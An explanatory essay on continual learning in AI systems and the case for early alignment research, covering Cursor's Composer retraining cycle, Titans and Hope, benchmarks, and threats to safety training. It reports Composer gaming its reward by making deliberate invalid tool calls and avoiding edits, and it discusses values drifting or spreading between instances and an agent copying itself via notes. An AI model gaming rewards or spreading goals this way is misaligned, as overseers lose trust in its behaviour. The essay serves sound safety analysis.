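# Whether to start alignment research on continual learning before frontier systems adopt it

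## What is continual learning, and what is the choice facing researchers?

Continual learning is an AI system's ability to keep changing in lasting ways after its release, based on what it encounters in use. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, has mostly dealt with static models, which stay the same until the developer releases a new version. If leading AI developers adopt continual learning, some findings about static models may no longer apply to the systems people use. Safety researchers therefore have to decide whether to start studying continual learning before those developers settle on a design or wait until they have.

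### Static models, from training to release

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a set of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model makes fewer errors.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model through an enormous body of text. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training lowers the average of −log P(next token | all the tokens before it), so the model learns to give more probability to the token that actually follows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which is good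 at continuing a text but, as Chen, Sun and colleagues note in *Beyond Static Models* (2026), poor at following instructions or holding a conversation.

Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. Developers fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from checking the answer. For other tasks, it often comes from people's preferences between responses, and this part is called alignment training. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Then they add software such as a chat interface, filters and access to tools, and release the product.

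Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the sequence from training to release as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, conversations with users don't change the model's weights. Developers may collect feedback and train a successor, but they test that model too before releasing it, so the public gets the same model that evaluators examined. The conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) pointed out that many current evaluation and alignment methods assume a single static model of this kind.

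### What counts as continual learning

In June 2026, Subramani, Arike and colleagues proposed in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* that a system is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. That test is close to yes-or-no, but a continual learner's effectiveness is a matter of degree. It depends on how constantly the system updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and abilities from those updates, and how well it keeps the abilities it already had. A coding assistant that keeps a short file of notes passes the basic test but learns rather little.

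Changes that revert, such as those lost when a conversation ends, do not count as "persistent". Forgetting is a separate failure, in which a later update overwrites an earlier ability.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) excludes a user's one-off fine-tuning of a model and a developer's release of a new version from continual learning. Someone has to decide to make each of those changes, whereas a continual learner adapts on its own as experience comes in.

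Definitions of continual learning vary. In older machine-learning research, it meant training a network on a sequence of tasks while maintaining its performance on the earlier ones, which Chen and colleagues give as the traditional definition. Barez reserves the term for changes to the weights, so a chatbot that looks up a user's name in stored notes does not count. A broader definition that includes stored notes suits a question about safety research better. If an assistant behaves differently in June because of a note it saved in May, it is no longer quite the system that evaluators tested, even if its weights are the same.

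### One correction at four levels

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where the change takes place and how long it lasts. Suppose that on Monday a programmer asks a coding assistant to install a software library. The assistant uses npm, a common tool for the job, and the programmer tells it that the team uses a rival tool, pnpm. On Friday the programmer asks for another library.

A frozen system handles every request independently. The correction affects nothing, not even a request one minute later, unless the programmer types it again.

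With in-context learning, the correction lasts as long as the session. A model produces each response from the contents of its context window, which in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, includes the user's instructions, the files the assistant has opened and its own earlier responses. Monday's correction stays in the window, so the assistant uses pnpm until the session closes. Friday's session starts with a fresh window, and the assistant makes the same mistake again. Pacchiardi and colleagues count this as the lowest level of continual learning. It is a borderline case under Subramani and colleagues' definition, because a session that ran for months could retain lessons long enough to matter.

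In storage-based learning, the weights stay fixed and the assistant writes the lesson down. Claude Code already does this. According to Anthropic's documentation, it saves notes drawn from the user's corrections and loads an index of them at the start of every later session. A line such as "always use pnpm, not npm" is then in the context window before the programmer types anything. If the programmer deletes the note, the assistant may well go back to npm. Even with the note in place, the assistant may not follow it, because Claude Code treats notes as context, not as enforced rules.

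Weight-based learning turns the correction into training data. An automatic procedure converts Monday's exchange into a small adjustment of the model's weights, and on Friday the assistant uses pnpm without any saved note. Nobody can remove the lesson by deleting a file. The lesson may also affect other tasks, because they all use the same weights. For example, the assistant might start using pnpm in a project that needs npm. Pacchiardi and colleagues place changes to a system's architecture, such as how its component models connect, at this level too.

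A single product can combine several of these levels. Both storage-based and weight-based learning can run separately for each user or feed one central system. If everyone's corrections go into one shared model, the assistant also changes for users who never corrected anything.

Let z be the system's internal state, which consists of its context, notes and weights. The system's response to an input x is a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question always produces draws from the same distribution. In a learning system each exchange can alter z, so Friday's answer to x may come from a different distribution than Monday's, and two copies that start out identical diverge as they serve different people.

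Evaluators can still stop the learning and test a frozen copy of the system, called a snapshot. They can treat the snapshot like any static model, but their results describe only its value of z.

### Bounded and legible updates

Two properties of the updates strongly affect how serious the risks are, according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of the series by Subramani and colleagues.

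Updates are bounded if they can move the system only a limited distance from the version its developer tested before release, and unbounded otherwise. Claude Code has a modest limit of roughly this kind. At the start of a session it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first, although it can open further notes as it works. This limits the amount of text, which is a weaker constraint than limiting the text's effects. For weight-based learning, Barez suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state, with automatic retesting if it strays. He adds that nobody has fully developed such a scheme.

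Updates are legible if people can read and edit them. Claude Code's notes are plain text files that a user can open, correct or delete. A change spread across a network's weights is usually opaque, because an engineer can list every weight that changed and still not know what the system learned. Barez compares removing a harmful lesson from the weights to brain surgery, and removing one from a document store to fixing a reference.

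Legibility is a matter of degree, and it does not depend only on whether an update is stored in notes or weights. An external store can hold a network's internal activations, which are long lists of numbers, instead of sentences, and researchers may learn to interpret some weight changes. A legible update can also have unpredictable effects. For example, Anthropic warns that when two written instructions conflict, Claude Code may follow either one.

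### Catastrophic forgetting

When a network trains on something new, its performance on what it learned earlier can fall sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is an old obstacle to weight-based learning.

The cause is a mismatch between the goal and the training procedure. Suppose a system has to learn tasks 1 to T, and let Lᵢ(θ) be its loss, or error, on task i when its weights are θ. The goal is to find weights that make the sum L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_T(θ) small. But the system meets the tasks one at a time, and if it trains only on data from the latest task, training pushes down only that task's loss. The other losses often rise, because all the tasks share the same weights and nothing in the procedure keeps those losses low.

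Chen and colleagues describe three traditional kinds of remedy. Rehearsal mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data, which requires storage and sometimes compromises privacy. Regularization penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Architecture-based methods typically freeze the original weights and add new ones for each task, which protects old abilities but can make it harder for training on one task to help with another.

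Safety researchers worry that a model that keeps learning could lose dispositions as well as skills. Barez points out that a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests depends on the same weights as its knowledge of programming. A system that keeps training on its users' reactions could lose that tendency without anyone intending it. Storage-based learning avoids this problem because it saves notes instead of changing weights, though the notes can still change what the assistant does.

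### Three ways to spend a year

Imagine a safety researcher, or a funder paying for one, with a single year of work to allocate.

The researcher could spend the year now on work specific to systems that keep learning. They might run an assistant with memory through a long series of simulated sessions and pause its learning at intervals to test it, which is close to what Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend. They could also train a small model repeatedly on user feedback and measure whether it still refuses the requests it refused before.

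The researcher could instead work on static models, expecting some of the results to carry over. This work might include developing better tests for deception or better methods for reading a network's internal workings. It could still be relevant to continual learning because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge, any snapshot of a learning system raises the same concerns as a frozen system. Evaluators will therefore need good tests for snapshots, whatever else they need.

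The researcher could also postpone work specific to continual learning until the leading developers have shown what their systems look like. In practice, this means holding back a grant or planning to change subject later. Unlike in the static-model option, the year of work still goes to learning systems, but it starts once the real designs are known.

Governments face a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma." Acting early may turn out to be useless or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies vulnerable.

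Five considerations bear on the researcher's version of the choice:

- Lead time is the interval between the start of research and the adoption of the kind of system it concerns, and it matters most for work that nobody can do quickly.
- Transfer is the degree to which a method or finding from static models still holds for learning systems; the more of it there is, the better the static-model option looks.
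- A testbed is a system and environment, available today, on which researchers can try out a claim about future learning systems, and early work can be only as informative as its testbeds are realistic.
- Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives relative to its importance, which affects what one more researcher adds.
- The chance of adoption is the probability that leading developers take up continual learning in a form close enough to the one researchers studied for the early results to be of use.

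## Have frontier systems already adopted it, and in what form will it come?

Popular chatbots and coding assistants already use storage-based learning, keeping notes from one session to the next. At least one commercial product, the coding model Composer, uses weight-based learning. It is unconfirmed whether any of the most capable general-purpose models also change their weights in response to use. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether notes will be enough in the long run, and experiments have not yet settled the question.

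### Memory features and skill files

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, describes memory features as standard in Claude and ChatGPT. Software summarizes a user's past conversations into a profile and inserts it into the context window of each new conversation when it begins. Coding agents, which carry out multi-step programming tasks using tools, also read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session.

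Many agents can also use skills. A skill is a folder of instructions and resources for one kind of task, such as preparing a company's monthly accounts. The agent opens the folder only when a task requires it, so a library of skills can be much larger than the context window. A skill that a person wrote is simply an instruction, but skills become part of continual learning if the agent writes or revises them because of something that happened in use.

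Machine-learning researchers increasingly treat this as real learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, counts both a model's weights and its "harness", the software around it, as places where a system can accumulate abilities.

Developers can improve storage-based learning without changing a model's weights after release. One method, Context-Folding, trains an agent in advance to split off a subtask, finish it, and keep only a short summary of the steps. The training makes the model better at deciding what to keep. According to the *Overhang* essay, an agent trained this way needs about a tenth as much active context.

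### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on its users' behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain the method, in a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. RL stands for reinforcement learning. Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it.
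2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts again.

Because the cycle is short, the data comes from the version of the model that Cursor is updating, or from one very close to it. Training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

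Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the new method, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are modest and don't show how much improvement builds up over hundreds of cycles.

Training on live users also rewarded some behaviour that Cursor didn't want. At first, Cursor discarded every example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so these calls never earned a negative reward. Composer began to make them deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward; otherwise, editing rates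 would have fallen sharply.

Composer is a borderline case of continual learning. Its weights change repeatedly because of what happens in deployment, which fits the definition. But each checkpoint stays fixed while people use it, and Cursor tests every one before release. In effect, Cursor still trains, freezes, evaluates and deploys in sequence, but does so several times a day. A two-week safety evaluation is too slow for that schedule.

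Cursor had already used this approach with Tab, its model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It trained Tab on which suggestions users accepted and rejected, and released new versions throughout the day. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

Composer 2.5, a later version of Composer, ranked third on an index of coding agents by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor built it by specializing the openly available weights of Kimi 2.5 for programming. Composer is strong evidence that a company can frequently update the weights of a competitive coding model. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose assistants, because their users rarely give feedback as quick and clear as keeping or deleting a line of code.

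### The leading general-purpose models

The *Overhang* essay said in early 2026 that no frontier model could learn by updating its weights after release. Later events are consistent with this but don't prove it is still true.

Anthropic and OpenAI still release improvements as separate, numbered versions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1*, and announced its successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

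Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized. Developers have an obvious point to make such a decision when they release numbered versions, but they would have to create one for a model that changed a little with every conversation.

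Numbered releases are only indirect evidence of whether a model uses continual learning, because a developer could also adjust its weights between versions. The release schedule therefore can't establish whether Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 uses it.

### How Titans and Hope update weights in use

Cursor collects data, trains and then releases. Two designs from Google Research go further and update some of their weights while they process text.

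Titans, which Google Research published in December 2024, adds a small memory network to a language model. Only this network changes while the model is in use. It stores associations between keys and values, which are lists of numbers that the model computes from the text. A key works roughly like a label, and its value is the information that the memory should return for it.

For each new piece of text, the design proceeds as follows:

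1. The model computes a key kₜ and a value vₜ from the text.
2. The memory network predicts a value from the key. Its error is ℓₜ(w) = ‖M(kₜ; w) − vₜ‖², where M is the memory network and w stands for its weights.
3. The model computes the gradient ∇ℓₜ, which gives the change in each weight that would increase the error fastest. A large gradient means that the text was surprising.
4. The model combines the new gradient with recent ones: sₜ = ηₜsₜ₋₁ − λₜ∇ℓₜ(wₜ₋₁).
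5. It then updates the memory: wₜ = (1 − αₜ)wₜ₋₁ + sₜ.

Here λₜ controls how strongly the new text affects the memory, ηₜ how long an earlier surprise keeps having an effect, and αₜ how much the memory forgets. Suppose a document introduces an unfamiliar code name for a project. The memory predicts the associated value badly, so the gradient is large and the update stores the link between the name and the project. The model can later recall this link by running a query through the memory network, without rereading the document.

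The model learns what to store and how quickly to forget during ordinary training, before release. In one variant, Memory as Context, the model processes text in segments. Before each one, it retrieves relevant material from the memory and puts it before the new text as extra tokens.

Hope comes from *Nested Learning*, a later paper by the same researchers. They observe that a standard language model learns at two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in the context window, adapts immediately but retains nothing once the context is gone. The rest of the network retains what it learned in training but doesn't change during use. Hope adds parts that learn at speeds in between.

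It does so with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Each block accumulates weight changes over a certain amount of text, then applies them all at once. A fast block might update every few hundred tokens and a slow one every hundred thousand. The fast blocks pick up new material, while the slow ones keep older material from being overwritten. Hope also changes the memory rule. In Titans, training fixes how the model computes keys, values and rates of forgetting, whereas in Hope those computations can also adapt during use.

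Both designs did well on tests that require a model to find and combine facts in very long texts. On one of these, BABILong, a fine-tuned Titans model stayed above 90% accuracy at a million tokens, and a fine-tuned Hope model did so at ten million. In another experiment, closer to learning on the job, a model had to learn to translate two rarely written languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in its context. An ordinary model lost most of its ability in the first language once it was given the second. A version with three levels of Hope's memory blocks nearly matched the performance it had when it learned one language alone.

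These experiments were small. According to the *Overhang* essay, the largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens, and the largest full Hope model had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. For the translation test and some others, the researchers took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, replaced parts of it with Hope's memory blocks, and trained it on 15 billion more tokens. Standard models still did better than the full Hope design at recalling items from short texts.

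Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from January 2026, reports more doubts. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said Hope probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Liu pointed out that people still have to supply prepared data, whereas a system that learned as humans do would collect its own. Google also didn't test whether Hope could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of *Nested Learning*, doubted the work was enough to solve continual learning.

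Titans and Hope count as continual learners only if someone saves the changed weights and loads them again for the next session.

A newer experiment has a similar limitation. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, without any training. The best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

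### The cost of separate weights for each user

Keeping a different set of weight changes for each user is expensive. A provider normally handles many users' requests in one batch, so the chips load the model's weights once and apply them to all the requests together. If each user's weights differ, the provider loses much of the savings from batching.

Keeping a separate copy of the weights for each user would also take a lot of storage. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for a million users would take about 16 petabytes, and frontier models are probably much larger. Titans needs less because only its memory network differs between users, although tracking recent gradients doubles the space required. Hope needs more than Titans because almost all its weights can change.

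Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Transformer compares the size of one such set to a short phone video. LoRA works well for small adjustments but poorly for teaching a model a very different skill.

Model copies that diverge as they serve different users also raise security and consistency problems, as IBM AI architect Gabe Goodhart warned in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*.

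These costs favour updates that many people share. Cursor's cycle already works this way, since all Composer users get the same checkpoint. The next step may be one set of weights per company. The *Overhang* essay predicts that businesses will pay for models that keep training on their code, documents and internal messages, and Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations. Weight-based systems will therefore probably be shared or company-wide before they are personal.

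### Will notes be enough?

Some commentators think developers won't need to update weights after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, but explains their case clearly in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). New employees often need six months to become productive. If a model could keep six months of work in its context window and reason well about all of it, it could learn the job without changing its weights. Context windows have grown quickly and may keep growing.

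Transformer quotes two people who are unconcerned about the absence of weight updates. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models would transform society even if they never gained continual learning. Someone could accept Mowshowitz's claim and still think weight-based learning would be much more useful.

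Frequent releases also reduce the need for continual learning. Ten weeks separated Fable 5.1 from Fable 5.2, and a developer can train each new version on recent events and on mistakes that users reported. This helps a business less if its useful lessons are private and specific to its own work.

The case for weight updates begins with the limits of context. The *Overhang* essay argues that finding the right item among millions of tokens is hard, and that a model reading its context probably recombines concepts it already has. Changing the weights might let it form new ones. Patel adds that a store of raw experience can't grow forever with every user. Compressing experience into weights saves space and may help a model generalize.

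Patel's main argument is that developers waste what their models could learn from real use. They now train models on tasks they can run thousands of times in simulation, such as fixing a bug in a copy of a program. Nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company that way, so the relevant lessons appear only when a system is at work in the world. Patel estimates that AI labs use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and says this work currently does almost nothing to improve the models.

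The disagreement depends on how well training on simulated tasks generalizes. If enough of this training produces a model that can learn almost any job from its context, notes and long contexts may suffice. Patel calls this an open empirical question. His argument about wasted data explains why companies would want to learn from deployment, but the system in use wouldn't have to change its own weights, because a developer could use that data to train the next static model.

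### Tests of learning through notes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much current systems improve with experience. Its benchmark, CL-Bench, covers six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Snorkel AI, one of the organizations behind the benchmark, says on its *Continual Learning Bench* page that it contains 301 problems. The problems in each area share a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through them.

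In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers what the labels mean should need fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

A strong model might score well without learning anything. To separate ability from learning, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start on every problem. They defined normalized gain as

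gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without).

If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement.

The benchmark compared 12 combinations of model and memory. These are the results for seven of them:

| Memory method | Model | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
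| Full history kept in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 |
| Claude Code, with automatic summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 |
| Full history kept in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 |
| ACE, a playbook revised after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 |
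| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for the notepads and ACE, but not for every system. Mem0 matched the full history on GPT-5.4, and the gap between Claude Code and the full history is well within the margin of error. The results show more clearly that no system achieved more than about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often generalized wrongly from a few cases or kept early beliefs after feedback had contradicted them.

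CL-Bench can't show whether notes or weight updates work better, because it tested no method that updates weights. Its sequences contain only tens of problems, and the models it tested were several versions old by December 2026.

More recent evidence suggests that models have become better at using notes. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research organization Epoch AI, models repeatedly play an obscure board game with 21 possible objectives. They can keep notes, and only their last two games count. Epoch AI compares a ten-game run with a two-game run, which leaves no time to practise. In July 2026, the extra practice brought no measurable benefit, and scores were sometimes lower. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from it in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three.

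That is a large change in three months, but extending the run to 18 games added little. An outside audit in July also found that agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. The later gains suggest that newer models do this less, and Epoch AI has observed that more capable models write better notes.

### Comparing notes with weight updates

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares the two approaches. It tests eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Two methods, GEPA and ACE, change only the model's written instructions. Four retrain its weights, and two compress context into small added or temporary components. The best method depended on what was changing.

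In the first setting, the model learned three unrelated tasks in order: using software tools, answering finance questions, and answering biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain vanished after the biology stage. Something like catastrophic forgetting can also happen to written instructions if each revision replaces useful earlier advice. SDFT, which retrains the weights while pulling the model's answers towards those of its previous version, was the steadiest method. Only SDFT ended at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

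The second setting used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The model had to learn the new facts without losing the ones that were still correct. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each question, balanced the two goals better. It improved on the changed facts by an average of 1.6 points and largely preserved the others.

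The ranking changed again in the third setting, where the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether their shares would rise. SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on future years, compared with about 50% for chance. GRPO did poorly because share prices are a noisy reward and it sometimes reinforced wrong answers. The written instructions didn't help with future years either.

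The last setting involved chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger Qwen model on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Retraining the smaller model's weights raised its rate from zero to 40.0%. But the training examples came from a stronger agent, so this second result shows learning from a teacher rather than from the model's own work.

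The study concludes that written instructions alone are insufficient in most of these settings. The results support that for an 8-billion-weight model, but they may apply less to frontier models, which write better notes and reason better about what they read. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on a frontier model, so notes may fail in small models for reasons that don't apply to larger ones. The results also give little support to the idea that a single design will win. A company might reasonably store facts that change in notes, where it can correct them, and use weight updates for skills.

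### Forecasts

There are several well-known forecasts of when continual learning will arrive, but most don't define it precisely enough to be scored. Transformer collected four of these forecasts in January 2026.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. With less than a month of the year left, models have become better at learning from notes, and Cursor has put frequent weight updates into production. But systems still missed most of the available improvement on CL-Bench, and no leading general-purpose model is publicly confirmed to learn continually through its weights. The forecast looks likely to fail if read strictly, though Douglas could claim partial success if useful learning through notes is enough.

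Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, but he gave no date for solving it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the field was "three or four or five" major papers away from a solution, also without giving a date.

Patel wrote in June 2025 that continual learning would not be solved within the next few years, and that period has not yet passed. Patel's later essay calls learning on the job the next big breakthrough, but the next breakthrough could still be years away.

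*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is more specific. In it, a fictional company starts updating its best model's weights every day in January 2027, a month from now, by training on data that the previous day's version produced. This is closer to Cursor's cycle than to Titans or Hope, although the data comes largely from the model's own work inside the company rather than from customers. If a real company did this only with an internal model, outside researchers might not find out until much later.

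## Which results about static models would still hold for learning systems?

Researchers could still apply most of the methods they developed on static models to a system that keeps learning, but their findings may not hold for long. For example, they could rerun a procedure for locating the parts of a network that produce refusals after the network changes, but an update can make their earlier answer wrong. Storage-based learning can change behaviour but leaves findings about the weights intact, while weight-based learning can change behaviour and invalidate those findings.

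### Safety training as the last change

Developers today release a model only after safety training and testing, and its weights then stay fixed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the June 2026 essay by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, calls this the "last-mover advantage" of safety work. Continual learning removes this advantage because the system keeps changing after release as it learns from its work and its users.

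According to the essay, continual learning would have three effects. Tests before release would reveal less about the system people actually use. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data would protect less, since the system could learn the material later. It would also be harder to design methods for supervising a model that might be working against its developer.

Samuel Knoche raises a similar objection in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. It is already hard to guarantee that a fixed function behaves safely on every input, and harder still if the function rewrites itself. Knoche adds that alignment training attaches behaviour to the concepts a model has at the time. Suppose a model refuses to help with deception, but months of work in a marketing department lead it to classify misleading claims as ordinary persuasion. It might then help write those claims while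 still refusing anything it regards as deception. Knoche concludes that it is unclear how much alignment work on static models transfers to ones that keep learning, not that the work is useless.

Part of Stephanie Chan's objection in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* is that many safety methods are applied before deployment and take a lot of resources to repeat. If repeating them took few resources, developers could run them again after each update.

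The drift could be deliberate or accidental. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning by malicious users from ordinary learning that happens to undo a system's safety training.

The last-change argument is much stronger for weight-based learning. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the next essay in the series by Subramani and colleagues, says that fixed weights would greatly ease most of these problems. Safety training isn't strictly the last influence on a static model either, because users supply instructions, documents and tools.

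### Three routes to changed values

Subramani and colleagues also worry that a system's goals could change after release through uncurated training data, reflection on its goals, or the spread of values between instances (separate running copies of a model).

The most straightforward difference is that a learning system trains on uncurated data after release. During post-training, developers choose the tasks, so they can drop the ones that reward cheating and include enough alignment training to keep the model behaving as intended. After release, the system learns from whatever its job provides, and the objective is to do that job well. Subramani and colleagues compare this with people at work, where staff whose firm rewards billable hours can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls because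 they went unpunished, which is a mild but real example of feedback rewarding the wrong thing.

A system might also change its values by thinking about them. The researcher Richard Ngo uses "value systematization" to mean that an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian has done this, because honesty and fairness now matter to them mainly as ways to increase welfare. The process may lead to conclusions that most people welcome, such as concern for animals, or that almost everyone would find atrocious, such as killing people to end their suffering.

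Several things could prompt an agent to reflect in this way. If it has to be both helpful and harmless, it will meet cases where it can't be both, and it may resolve them by ranking one goal above the other. It may also face situations that its instructions don't cover. Developers may even ask for reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, where it says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and endorse them. A learning system can save the conclusions it reaches.

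*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* takes two counterarguments seriously. Agents may reflect on their strategies but never on their highest goals, or alignment training may give them values good enough to survive reflection.

Values could also spread between instances. At present, an instance mostly has to spread its values through people. For example, some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post text online that helps others elicit the same persona. Instances that share a memory or weight updates could influence each other directly. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because an instance with that desire has a reason to pass it on to later ones.

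These processes could reinforce one another. For example, an agent might pick up a bad goal from its work, make that goal more coherent through reflection, and then pass it on through a shared memory.

Reflection, spread and uncurated data can all operate through written notes as well as through weights, so fixed weights are not a complete defence. Legible notes make changes easier to spot, but if everything an agent has learned is in a few files, it can also reproduce itself by copying them, without stealing any weights. For now, concern about reflection and spread rests mostly on reasoning about future systems, while uncurated data has closer parallels in existing products.

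### Alignment and character training

Alignment training is useful after release only if the dispositions it produces last. The same is true of character training, which aims to give a model a consistent personality and values.

When a system learns by storing notes, deleting the notes restores the original system. While the notes remain, a model that refuses a request in an empty session might accept it after reading dozens of notes that describe the user as a trusted professional.

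When a system learns by updating its weights, its dispositions themselves can change. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, imagines a coding assistant whose users sometimes object when it refuses. Many who object are security professionals with good reasons for asking. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may learn that people who object usually have legitimate reasons, and refuse less and less over thousands of conversations without anyone having attacked it.

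Developers could respond by repeating the training. Subramani and colleagues suggest giving a model a small amount of character training every day before it goes back into use, but Chan says that post-training with reinforcement learning is too large and expensive to repeat. They can both be right, because the daily training would be much smaller than the original training. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that frequent reinforcement learning is affordable when all users share one model. It would be far more expensive if each user had separate weights.

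Repeating alignment training also might not work, because a developer who can quickly teach a system new skills can't necessarily correct its values as quickly, and has to notice the problem first. Character training that survives later fine-tuning would reduce the need for repetition, and is probably the best example of research on static models that would also help with learning systems.

### Pre-release testing

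Pre-release tests assume that evaluators and users have the same system.

Storage-based learning weakens this assumption. Evaluators can now run a model automatically through thousands of scenarios, but the model usually starts with an empty memory. Evaluators could write artificial notes, but months of real work are hard to imitate because a note from June may depend on a decision in April, which followed a complaint in February. They could instead test deployed systems at intervals, though this would be expensive. Developers might also test without realistic memories and hope that the results generalize. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that this would be enough for text-based learning with sufficiently bounded updates.

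With weight-based learning, every update produces a model that nobody has tested. If evaluators repeat the same tests, the system may also learn to pass them without becoming safer, a problem Chan compares to overfitting. Evaluators can prevent the system from learning directly from the tests by using a snapshot with learning switched off, but they can't entirely prevent selection. If a developer keeps only the updates that pass a test, then over hundreds of rounds it will favour systems that do well on that test, whether or not they are safer.

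Many individual tests would still be useful, especially those that don't depend on a fixed list of correct answers. Chan recommends metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system's answers stay consistent when something irrelevant changes. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way at night as during the day. Evaluators can check this in 2025 and again in 2030, even if the laws change in between.

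### Filtering of pretraining data
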